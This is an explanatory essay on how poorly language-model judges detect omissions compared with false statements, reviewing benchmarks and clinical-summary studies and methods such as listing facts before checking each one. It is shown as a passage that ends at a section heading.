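It is often reasonable to doubt that something exists when you have never heard of it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a database uses a certificate that expires. If it does, an engineer who has run the database for ten years has a 90 percent chance of knowing, and a new colleague has a 30 percent chance. Neither has heard of one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the certificate exists falls to 9 percent for the engineer (0.05 ÷ 0.55) and 41 percent for the colleague (0.35 ÷ 0.85). The engineer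 is therefore right to be more sceptical, as long as the 90 percent is correct. But if another team installed the certificate last year without telling anyone, the engineer was no more likely than the colleague to know about it. If the certificate then expires and causes an outage, the engineer will dismiss the true cause more confidently than the colleague will.

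## How well language models notice omissions when they review

Checking every AI-written text by hand is slow, so companies often give the job to a second language model, known as a judge. Judges are fairly good at finding false statements but much worse at finding omissions, even when the missing item is in a document they were given.

### Finding a deleted line

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests about the simplest version of the task. It gives a model an original document and a copy with about 10 percent of its lines removed at random, and asks for the missing lines. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The score is F1, which combines coverage and precision, so a model can't do well by repeating the whole original.

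The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2 percent. It scored 95.4 percent on the number sequences and 87.3 percent on the poems, but only 30.9 percent on the code, where no model scored above 40 percent. GPT-4o averaged 42.0 percent. These scores are now dated, since they describe models from mid-2025. A short conventional program can make the same comparison perfectly and is the better tool whenever an omission is an exact deletion.

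To test whether the models struggled with omissions specifically or just with the number of edits, the researchers reversed the task for three of them. They inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code at the same rate and asked the models to find them. The models scored about 99.5 percent on the poems and at least 86.2 percent on the code. On average, they scored 56.9 points lower at finding omissions.

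The choice of insertions probably explains part of that gap. A sentence about Harry Potter looks out of place in a computer program even to someone who has never seen the original, while a deleted line may leave no visible trace. For poems, inserting other lines by the same poet would have been a fairer comparison.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. Each position in the text has a key, k, which is a list of numbers. The model compares the keys with a query, q, that represents what it is looking for at that moment. Leaving out a scaling factor, the formula is

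weight on position i = e^(q · kᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(q · kⱼ) over all positions j)

A deleted line has no position in the edited copy, so the model has no attention key for the gap and can't attend to it. The model can still attend to the line in the original, but it must then establish that nothing in the copy matches that line.

To test the attention hypothesis, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. A row of underscores also helped, but less. These results fit the hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations, because the markers also reveal how many lines are missing and where, which would help a person comparing two copies of a poem too.

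The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, possibly because scattered gaps are harder to follow than long ones. This is a problem for reviewing good drafts, which have few omissions. Reasoning raised scores by only 7.9 percent on average and added about 8,000 tokens of text, more than the length of the two documents together.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

A reviewer of a summary has a harder job, because the wording differs from the source and a missing sentence is not necessarily an omission. To test judges in this setting, Fox and colleagues needed clinical notes that certainly lacked a particular important fact. They couldn't assume that clinicians' own notes were complete, because every one they checked differed from its transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they describe how they built their own:

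1. A model listed the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and gave a quotation to support each one. Three further checks looked for unsupported, trivial or missing facts.
2. Models repaired a note until it agreed with the list. This became the clean note.
3. A model mapped every place where the clean note stated each fact, because 32 percent of the facts appeared more than once.
4. The researchers removed one fact to make a damaged copy.
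5. Models from two different families checked that the fact was gone and that the copy still read naturally.

The repetition made step 4 surprisingly difficult, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed the final check. The researchers also deliberately made copies that kept part of the fact, or a full restatement of it, elsewhere in the note. The main test used 293 copies with an omission, 202 copies with an added or altered statement, and the 112 clean notes they came from.

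The clean notes are complete only relative to the lists in step 1. To check those lists, the team ran the same extraction on consultations they had written themselves, with known facts. It recovered 646 of 650 facts, excluding three of the 30 consultations, whose lists failed the checks.

The team then tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model. The designs combined three choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It gave either one verdict or eight, which the researchers combined.

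| Judge looks for | Answer | Verdicts | Paired score, commission errors | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Unsupported statements | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Unsupported statements | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Unsupported statements | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
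| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The paired score is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the damaged copy below its clean original, counting each tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 for commission errors and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Ties account for many of the near-chance scores. When the judge looked for both kinds of error and gave a single score out of 10, it rated the damaged copy lower in 27 percent of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63 percent. The paired score was therefore 0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2 = 0.585.

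A judge could do well on this measure and still be useless in a hospital, where only one version of each note exists. Suppose a judge gives a brief note 6 out of 10 and its damaged copy 5, and gives a detailed note 9 and its damaged copy 8. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its paired score is perfect. If the hospital flags every note below 7, it will flag both versions of the brief note and neither version of the detailed one. That is chance performance, because it catches half of the omissions and also flags half of the clean notes.

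On single notes (the last two columns of the table), the yes/no judges that looked for omissions flagged about 40 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of the clean notes. In the scribe audit by the same team, 15.4 percent of notes had a verified omission. At that rate, the judge with eight yes/no verdicts would flag about 337 of 1,000 notes, and only 65 of those would have an omission. A flag would raise the probability of an omission from 15 to 19 percent, so a doctor would learn very little from it.

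Some of the omissions were debatable because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. But in 55 of the 61 pairs the team built with a full restatement, the restatement was under a different heading, where a doctor who looked only in the expected place would miss it. The best judge was close to guessing on copies with a full restatement, with a paired score of 0.526. When no trace of the fact remained, the best paired score was still only 0.690.

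All the commission errors came from an earlier round of construction, which could have made them easier to spot. This is less likely to explain the whole gap because, in a separate test, the best judge scored 0.827 on errors from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts labelled by physicians. There is no comparable outside check on the omissions.

### Changes that did not help

Each of the three choices in the judge's design slightly raised the paired score for omissions. The average gain was 0.052 from asking about missing facts, 0.053 from using a numerical score and 0.036 from using eight verdicts. None of them made it much easier to classify a single note as damaged or clean. The judge flagged more notes of both kinds when asked about missing facts, and fewer of both when it used a numerical score.

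The MEDEC texts show this effect clearly because their errors are all wrong statements, not omissions. Telling the judge to check for completeness as well made it more likely to flag both faulty and correct texts. It flagged 96.8 percent of the faulty texts, up from 87.8 percent, and 72.9 percent of the correct texts, up from 52.8 percent.

AUC can distinguish real improvement from this kind of shift. It is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen faulty text below a randomly chosen correct one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a text. On the MEDEC texts, AUC was about 0.80 with the first prompt and 0.81 with the second. For omissions in the clinical notes, it ranged from 0.503 to 0.575 across the eight designs, where random guessing would give 0.5.

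Fox and colleagues also tested a judge that their company uses in its own evaluations. Its prompt said that omissions are not errors, and it caught 16.4 percent of omissions. Deleting that line did not help, and the judge then caught 13.1 percent. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6 percent. The judge flagged 12.1 percent of the clean notes with all three versions of the prompt. A developer who wants a judge to look for omissions therefore has to ask for them, although this judge still missed about three out of four.

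The team also tried GEPA, a program that rewrites a judge's prompt based on its mistakes and keeps the versions that score better. The rewritten prompt for the best of the eight judges improved its paired score by only 0.004 on consultations held back from the search. With a prompt from an earlier search, the judge caught 23.0 percent of omissions but flagged 21.9 percent of clean notes. That prompt told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one, which turns out to be good advice, but the judge had no room to follow it.

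The judges all ran without reasoning and could write at most 1,024 tokens, settings the team chose to match what companies can afford. When the team gave the plain scoring judge a large reasoning budget, its paired score for omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670 on a subset of the notes. A hand-written prompt with eight worked examples gained almost nothing from the same budget. Reasoning also improved the scores for commission errors, so it didn't close the gap between the two error types.

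### How far the result extends

A second model family also scored lower on omissions than on commission errors, but it was better at judging single notes. The researchers ran two of the designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.951 and 0.961 on commission errors and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions. With the better design, Gemini caught 19.9 percent of omissions and flagged 2.1 percent of clean notes, while the GPT model with the same design caught 4.7 percent and flagged 5.7 percent. If every score below a perfect 10 had counted as a flag, Gemini would have caught 44.9 percent of omissions and flagged 9.6 percent of clean notes.

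That last figure is within the paper's 10 percent limit for a usable judge. The researchers found the threshold after seeing the scores, and it works only because Gemini gave most clean notes exactly 10, so it might fail on other notes. Gemini also did some reasoning, which its provider doesn't let users switch off. Still, the result means that the poor detection on single notes is partly specific to one model with reasoning disabled. The difference between omissions and commission errors is better established.

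Among 261 notes written by real AI scribes, the best GPT judge flagged 29.9 percent of those with a verified omission and 9.8 percent of those in which the earlier audit had found no errors. These results look much better than 8.3 and 6.5 percent, but the real notes often had several errors each, so the judge may have been reacting to a false statement in the same note.

Fox and colleagues did the study at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fail. They have published the prompts, the constructed notes and the judges' answers on those notes, so others can check the central result.

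A study from another institution, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia and colleagues, 2026), offers some support. It tested judges that assess whether a medical chatbot's answers are complete. According to Fox and colleagues, DeLucia's team found AUC values between chance and slightly above it, and concluded that better rubrics and prompts mostly shifted the threshold. The task was different, however. The study also did not test commission errors, so it can't show whether judges find omissions harder to detect than commission errors.

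### Reviewing an answer key

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen and colleagues tested reviewers that had to rely on their own knowledge, whereas a clinical judge can consult a transcript. Each of the 240 items gave a definition, an example sentence and a key meant to list every word with that meaning. The researchers made three keys for each item: a correct one, one with two wrong words added, and one with two valid words removed. The reviewing model saw one key at a time and had to say which words to remove and which to add.

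| Reviewer | Planted additions caught | Planted omissions restored | Correct words removed per sound key | Unlisted words added per sound key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught planted additions about six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also added an average of more than five words to keys that needed none.

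Planted additions are easier to catch by chance than omissions. If a key has five valid words and two wrong ones, a reviewer who crosses out two at random will catch each wrong word 29 percent of the time, while one who adds a random English word will almost never hit the missing one. The smaller models crossed out about two correct words in every error-free key, so part of their success with planted additions came from crossing out words freely.

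The researchers then tried a stronger reviewer, GPT-5.1, and added an easier task based on their lists of 15 words with a simple rule. The key was supposed to contain every word that fitted the rule, so the reviewer could find any omission by going through the list. To account for indiscriminate editing, the researchers subtracted the share of correct keys to which GPT-5.1 made the same kind of edit.

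| Task | Planted error | Caught | Same kind of edit to sound keys | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with a given meaning | Addition | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 |
| Words with a given meaning | Omission | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 |
| Words from a list of 15 | Addition | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 |
| Words from a list of 15 | Omission | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 |

Before the subtraction, GPT-5.1 caught additions only about 1.5 times as often as omissions on both tasks. After the subtraction, only the advantage for additions is still clear. The +9.2 for omissions on the 15-word lists could be zero, because its 95 percent range is −1.3 to +19.7.

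The subtraction understates how well GPT-5.1 finds missing words. To catch an omission, it had to name the deleted word, but adding any word to a sound key counted as a false alarm. Suppose five of the 15 words fit the rule and the researchers delete two from the key, leaving 12 words outside it. One random addition would then have only an 8 percent chance of restoring a particular missing word. A rate of 63.6 percent can't be mostly luck unless GPT-5.1 added a large part of the list. On the first task, some false alarms were probably real synonyms that the reference dictionary lacks. Still, the adjusted figures show that an addition by GPT-5.1 is poor evidence that the key was incomplete.

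A review that mainly deletes things can make a text look better without making it more complete. Suppose a question has eight valid answers and its answer key lists five of them plus two wrong ones. Removing both wrong answers raises precision from 71 to 100 percent, but coverage stays at 63 percent. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in a system that wrote school test questions and reviewed its own answer keys. Over successive rounds of review, wrong answers became less common and missing answers more common. Among the faulty keys that an automated grader identified, 316 had missing answers and 33 had wrong ones. When rerun on such questions, the grader repeated only a quarter of its failing verdicts, so the ratio is a rough guide.

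### Whether a review can show that nothing is missing

Chen and colleagues also argue that no reviewer who checks candidates one at a time can certify that a list is complete, even if the reviewer can always tell whether an item belongs on it. They assume that the reviewer can't check every unlisted candidate and hasn't been told how many items there should be or which categories they should cover.

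The outage briefing lists three causes. Suppose there are 1,000 conceivable causes, and a reviewer asks about 200 of the 997 unlisted ones and learns that none belongs on the list. That leaves 797 unexamined. Perhaps none of those belongs on the list either, or perhaps the expired certificate does. The reviewer would have received the same answers in both cases, so the answers can't show which is true. To tell the two cases apart, the reviewer would have to name the certificate, which the briefing's writer failed to do.

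Wrong entries are different, because the list names them. Three questions are enough to check all three causes in the briefing.

The proof is correct, but it concerns certainty and applies to people as much as to models. It doesn't explain why models overlook omissions they could find. A reviewer needs at most 15 questions to check everything on the 15-word lists, so the proof's first assumption fails there, yet GPT-5.1 still missed more than a third of the deleted words. With reasoning switched on, the same model scored 0.98 when writing such lists itself. It might have done better by making its own list and comparing the two, as the better methods for checking clinical notes do. A consultation also contains a limited number of facts, so a judge can check them all if somebody has first extracted them properly.

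The second assumption can fail too. If a manual gives five causes for an error message and the briefing lists three of them, the engineer knows that two are missing before finding out which. Chen and colleagues accept this but note that reviewers rarely have such a count when nobody knows the full set. They did not test reviewers who had a count, a checklist of categories or help from a different model.

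In a real investigation, a reviewer can also ask about many causes at once. For example, an engineer could try to connect to the database from the machine it runs on. If that works, the disk and the connection limit are probably fine, and the fault is more likely to be in the network or in how the servers identify themselves to each other. That result directs attention to a group of causes that includes the expired certificate, even if nobody has thought of certificates yet. The proof doesn't cover such tests, because it assumes the reviewer can ask only about individual candidates they can name.

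A reviewer can also treat some of the 997 unlisted causes as more likely than others. A colleague who remembers installing the certificate might ask about it first. Company records can help too. In the invented company's records, the true cause was missing from 15 percent of first briefings. Suppose that five causes on a checklist account for 12 of those 15 percentage points. Adding these five causes to the briefing reduces the chance that it omits the true cause from 15 percent to 3 percent, though it doesn't prove that the briefing is complete. If omitting the true cause means losing 500 minutes, the expected loss falls from 75 minutes to 15.

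## Checking a summary for omissions against its source

A judge that has the source document can go through the transcript one fact at a time, checking whether the note records the patient's allergy, then whether it records the dose, and so on. Someone can verify each answer. This avoids the open question "is anything missing?", which most of the judge designs in the clinical tests failed to handle. The hard part is choosing which facts to check, and the available methods differ mainly in how they choose.

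### List the facts, then look for each one

Enumerate-then-check means listing what should be present before looking for each item in the text. Fox and colleagues built a version for clinical notes that works in five steps:

1. One model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts with evidence for each. A program stops the run if it finds passages from the note in the prompt.
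2. A second model removes duplicates, facts that the transcript doesn't support, and details that nobody would expect in a note. It grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A third model reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the grades, so it can't search harder for the important facts.
4. The second model looks again for the facts marked absent. It can restore one only by quoting the words in the note that state it, and a program confirms that those words are there.
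5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The grades follow a written rubric. A fact is critical if an error in it could plausibly change what the next clinician does or remove a safeguard for the patient. It is supporting if the error would only weaken the record, and peripheral if the error would have no clinical consequence.

In an invented consultation, a man shows a doctor an infected cut on his left hand, which he got from a broken window three days ago. He says that the antibiotic clindamycin gave him a rash last year, and that he had trouble parking. The doctor finds no fever and prescribes a different antibiotic, flucloxacillin, 500 mg four times a day for a week. She tells him to go to hospital if the redness spreads. The AI scribe's note reads: "Infected cut, left hand, three days. No fever. Flucloxacillin 500 mg four times daily for seven days. Advised when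 to seek help."

The second step removes the parking, and the rest of the list might look like this:

| Fact in the transcript | Grade | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Infected cut on the left hand for three days | critical | fully |
| Cut himself on a broken window | supporting | absent |
| Rash after clindamycin last year | critical | absent |
| No fever | critical | fully |
| Flucloxacillin, 500 mg four times a day for seven days | critical | fully |
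| Go to hospital if the redness spreads | critical | partly |

The system flags the note and shows the doctor the missing reaction to clindamycin, its grade and the supporting words from the transcript. Leaving out the broken window would not trigger a flag by itself, because it is only a supporting fact. The vague advice would not trigger one by itself either, because it counts as partly present even though the note no longer mentions the redness.

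Real lists are longer, averaging about 38 facts after the second step. The fourth step restored 79 of 299 facts marked absent, but this hardly changed how well the system separated damaged notes from clean ones.

### How many omissions the methods find

The pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the 293 notes with a planted omission and 2.7 percent of the 112 clean notes. A single prompt, the list-and-check prompt from the automatic search, found more of the omissions, although it had failed when the judge had no room to reason. With reasoning switched on and a limit of 12,000 tokens, the judge gave nearly every clean note 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note with a lower score.

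| | Pipeline | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the doctor receives | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation | A score below 10 |

The single prompt's price is for one run, but its detection figures come from a majority vote of three runs. Individual runs caught slightly more omissions than the majority vote (38.6 to 41.0 percent) and flagged 6.2 to 9.8 percent of the clean notes.

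Both methods miss most omissions, but their flags are worth reading. If 15.4 percent of notes have an omission, as in the scribe audit, the pipeline would flag about 61 of every 1,000 notes, and 38 of those would have an omission. The single prompt would flag about 110, of which 57 would have an omission. The ordinary judge with eight yes/no verdicts needed 337 flags to catch 65 notes with omissions.

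These rates come from notes that were complete apart from one planted omission, whereas real notes have gaps in many places. Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7 percent of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4 percent of those in which the audit verified no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1 percent and 44.2 percent, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms are probably real omissions, because the audit's reviewers did not count any omission they could defend. Still, a hospital could not simply copy the paper's thresholds. With a stricter threshold chosen on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2 percent of the notes with an omission and 5.2 percent of the others.

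Much of the pipeline's success comes from its last step. Averaging the verdicts on all the facts into a coverage score works less well because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the average. Clean notes scored 0.953 and damaged ones 0.929. On a subset with 131 damaged notes, a threshold on this average caught 7.6 percent of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent using the same verdicts. Both methods flagged 2.1 percent of the clean notes. The researchers devised the rule after seeing those verdicts, which would normally be a reason to doubt the result, but it also caught 27.8 percent of the omissions outside that subset.

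Asking for a separate verdict on each fact helps more than providing the list alone. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the finished list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A simpler pipeline that had to mark every fact as present or absent scored 0.79. Similarly, in the experiment with word lists, the largest model did much better when it had to write yes or no beside every word.

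However, the pipeline is poor at finding commission errors. It only checks whether the transcript's facts are in the note, so an invented examination finding doesn't count against the note. A hospital that used it would need a second check for false statements. The single prompt compares the two texts in both directions, and its paired score for commission errors was 0.978.

### Whether the test favours the method

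The pipeline closely resembles the procedure that created the test. Both begin by listing the facts in a transcript, and the same model wrote both sets of lists. The pipeline might therefore do well only because it looks for the kind of fact that the researchers removed.

Fox and colleagues reply that a cruder checker ranked damaged notes below clean ones just as well, although it used different prompts and a different model to list facts. They add that their extraction method had recovered nearly all the facts that people had written down for invented consultations.

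Their other evidence is a physician's review of ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician did not know which system had given which verdict, or whether anyone had edited the note, and sided with the pipeline all ten times. One note left out a clindamycin allergy, and another left out a positive Murphy's sign, which is pain under the ribs that suggests an inflamed gallbladder. But the physician was an author of the paper and had designed the materials, and ten cases are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 72 percent. A review of disagreements also can't show how many omissions both systems missed.

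The cruder checker is a good but incomplete answer to the worry about shared prompts and models, because it too works from a list of facts, and every omission in the test is a fact missing from such a list. The commercial notes are better evidence, since nobody planted omissions in them. The pipeline flagged 45 of the notes that had a verified omission, and in 34 of these it named the same fact as the audit, according to a comparison of the wording. However, the same team produced the audit, and no outside clinician has checked the verdicts of either method.

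### A fact that survives elsewhere in the note

Neither method can detect that a fact is missing from its proper place if it remains elsewhere in the note. Suppose the scribe's note has an empty allergy section, but the plan says "flucloxacillin, as clindamycin caused a rash". The third step finds the fact in the plan and marks it as present. Of 57 test notes in which the missing fact was fully restated elsewhere, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about the same rate as for clean notes.

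A doctor who reads only the allergy section before prescribing would miss a rash recorded elsewhere in the note. The methods are arguably right not to count this as an omission, because the note does contain the fact. In 37 of the 61 such notes that the researchers built, the surviving statement was in the assessment or plan, where someone who read the whole note would find it. Fox and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, scoring each section separately to check whether the allergy section itself records the rash.

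### Other standards of importance

The rubric is only one way to decide which missing facts matter. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, had already used a list of facts to find omissions, but they judged each fact by its effect on the diagnosis. In their method, GPT-4 reads a conversation between a patient and a clinician and proposes up to ten possible diagnoses. It rates each fact's importance as 1, 0.5 or 0.1. It also groups the facts that support or contradict each diagnosis by the bodily process they point to, such as inflammation. The weight of an omitted fact is then

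weight = the larger of its importance and 1 ÷ (number of facts in its group)

If a fact belongs to several groups, the smallest group determines its weight. Fever, headache and chills may all point to inflammation, so each has a weight of at least 1/3, and a summary could omit one of them without hiding that possibility. If a patient's love of iceberg lettuce is the only fact that points to Listeria, a food-borne infection, its weight is 1, however trivial the fact looks or unlikely the infection seems.

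MED-OMIT's weighting protects the evidence for low-prior hypotheses better than a rubric that grades each fact by its likely consequences. In the consultation about the cut, the broken window is the only fact suggesting that glass is still in the wound, so MED-OMIT would give it a weight of 1, provided that GPT-4 had listed that possibility.

Three doctors reviewed GPT-4's judgements on 330 facts. They agreed with it 80 percent of the time on whether the summary omitted a fact, and 89.3 percent of the time on how important the fact was. Importance is unlikely to be the easier question. The review form was already filled in with GPT-4's answer on importance, which the doctors could change, but it did not include GPT-4's answer on omission. The higher figure therefore probably reflects some reluctance to overrule GPT-4.

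Lin and colleagues judge what a summary should include by what clinicians have included in theirs. They trained their system, OmitEHR, on 5,000 hospital stays with clinician-written summaries. GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the patients' notes with those summaries and found no counterpart for 63.5 percent of them. A much smaller model then learned to predict which sentences a clinician would include. For a new patient, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences with the highest predictions and uses a language model to check whether the AI-written summary covers each one. Any that it doesn't cover are possible omissions.

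In the review of 25 hospital stays, OmitEHR found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a full language-model pipeline that asked GPT-5-mini to rate the importance of every sentence. For omissions that both clinicians confirmed, the averages were 2.8 and 0.7. Both systems used the same model to check coverage, and the clinicians didn't know which system had proposed each candidate omission, so OmitEHR's learned standard of importance is the most likely reason for the difference. OmitEHR was also cheaper, at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, because its language model read 100 sentences instead of the whole record.

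The review included no decoys, so it can't show how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a sentence that didn't matter. It also doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed.

### Measuring coverage without importance

Some methods test only whether a summary covers the source. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) describes EmbedKDECheck, which runs on an ordinary processor without a large language model. It turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with related meanings close together. It then estimates how densely the summary's words fill each region of that space and gives a high omission score to source words in sparse regions. If a report says that a patient had a hepatectomy (the removal of part of the liver) and no infection afterwards, but the summary mentions only surgery, "hepatectomy"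 and "infection" score highly. An irrelevant word, such as one about parking, might also score highly because the method cannot tell which words matter.

EmbedKDECheck reached an F1 of 0.91 on synthetic French hospital reports, compared with 0.85 for the best method based on GPT-4. But the researchers created the incomplete summaries by deleting about half of each report's sentences before GPT-4 summarised it, and omissions that large are much easier to detect than one missing allergy.

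Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for single missing facts by changing the source. Suppose a meeting transcript says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. The method changes this to "two thirds" and asks how probable a language model finds the same summary before and after the change:

drop = average log-probability of the summary's words given the original source − the same average given the altered source

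The calculation uses tokens, which are often parts of words. When "nearly three quarters" is replaced in the source, a summary that repeats the phrase should become less probable because it now contradicts the source. The probability of a summary that says only "a large share" should fall less, so a small drop is a sign of omission. The method averages the drop over up to three replacements, such as "one half" and "one third", so that the result depends less on any one of them.

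The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a particular fact and the other omitted it. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.83 across four language models. AUROC (also called AUC) is the chance of ranking a random faulty text as worse than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best alternative, a small model that checked whether the summary implied the fact, reached 0.64. A local English version of EmbedKDECheck scored 0.50.

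The drop depends partly on wording, however. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of rewriting the fact without changing its meaning, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. In one case, changing "simple" to "straightforward" in the source reversed the order of the two summaries. A high score therefore can't show by itself that a fact is missing. Somebody also has to choose the fact first, so the method could replace the step that looks for each fact in the note, but not the steps that list and grade the facts.

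### Disagreement over which facts matter

Disagreements between graders affect any rule that depends on grades. Fox and colleagues had two successive models from one company grade 171 possible errors without a rubric. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.18, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. One model called 52 of the errors supporting, and the other called 37 of those critical. With the rubric, two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.66 on a larger set. An outside clinician who applied the same rubric to 12 errors matched the existing grade nine times and was one grade away on the other three.

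The rubric doesn't settle how important a missing fact must be to trigger a flag. The physician author re-graded ten of the facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule and at first called only one critical. After a second look with the machine's grades and more context, the number rose to six. The physician considered all ten clinically material, but a hospital that used this physician's first grades would have received far fewer flags. When the threshold was lowered so that missing supporting facts also triggered a flag, the pipeline caught 59.0 percent of the omissions but flagged 35.7 percent of the clean notes.

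Clinicians also disagree with each other. Two of them reviewed OmitEHR's 250 candidate omissions. At least one judged 141 to be meaningful, but both did so for only 71. Some of a detector's apparent errors may therefore reflect disagreement between clinicians.

A standard learned from past summaries needs no rubric, but it reproduces the omissions in those summaries. If hurried clinicians rarely recorded that a patient lived alone, the model would learn to treat that fact as unimportant and would not flag a summary that left it out. This is a realistic worry, because Fox and colleagues found that clinicians' own notes often lack facts from the consultation. The small model trained on billed diagnoses had a similar problem, since it learned to leave out dangers that the bills did not record.

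A better standard of importance would still not help with a hypothesis that the source never mentions. Suppose a piece of glass is lodged in the man's hand, but neither he nor the doctor thinks of it. The transcript won't mention this possibility, so a note that mentions only an infection can be completely consistent with it. MED-OMIT might list the glass as a possible diagnosis, but it uses that list to weigh the facts and doesn't check whether the summary includes the diagnoses. At most, it could flag that the note leaves out the broken window, and the next doctor would still have to work out what the window might mean.

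## Finding a missing hypothesis when no source lists it

A reviewer can use a transcript to work out which facts a clinical note should contain, but no document lists every possible cause of a database outage. To find hypotheses missing from a briefing on the outage, the reviewer needs a second list to compare it with. The reviewer can then decide whether any hypothesis found only on the second list belongs in the briefing.

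Whoever makes the second list has to work independently of the briefing. A reviewer who starts from the briefing's three causes will probably divide the probability among them, as the students did with the shortened fault trees.

### Listing hypotheses before reading the report

The easiest way to get a second list of possible causes is for the reviewer to write one from the raw evidence before opening the report. Memory research gives one reason for this order. Since an experiment by Slamecka in 1968, psychologists have repeatedly found that people who see some of the words from a memorised list recall fewer of the others than people who see none. Thinking of causes differs from recalling words, but a reviewer who has just read about releases, connections and disks may similarly struggle to think of certificates.

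*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that writing first also changes how people use AI advice. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step didn't make them slower. Writing first therefore protects people from bad advice but also makes them resist good advice. That resistance matters less when a reviewer is looking for omissions, because adding the certificate doesn't require rejecting anything in the briefing.

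Reviewers can't list a cause they have never heard of, so it helps to ask other people. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used 1,572 cases from an online platform where doctors rank possible diagnoses in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians*. Individuals had the correct diagnosis among their top three 62.5 percent of the time. When the researchers merged the lists of nine doctors and kept the top three, the figure was 85.6 percent. The merged list was no longer than an individual's, so the gain can't come from listing more diagnoses.

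A second model is cheaper than eight more doctors, but models often miss the same things. They may also be worse at listing possible diagnoses than their diagnostic scores suggest. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which models named the final diagnosis accurately but did worse at listing the possible ones. People and models may do better together than either does alone. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller and colleagues, 2025) found that mixed groups beat groups of doctors and groups of models, because doctors and models tend to make different mistakes.

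Separate runs of one model can help too. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. The panel starts with a short description of a patient and asks questions or orders tests until it is ready to give a diagnosis. On 304 difficult published cases, one panel was right 81.9 percent of the time. When several panels worked separately and another panel chose among their answers, accuracy rose to 85.5 percent. But the average cost of tests also rose from $4,735 to $7,184, so some of the gain may have come from extra test results rather than extra hypotheses.

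The second author also needs the original evidence. If the briefing omits the database log, a colleague who relies on its account of the outage won't know about the log.

### Checklists and assigned questions

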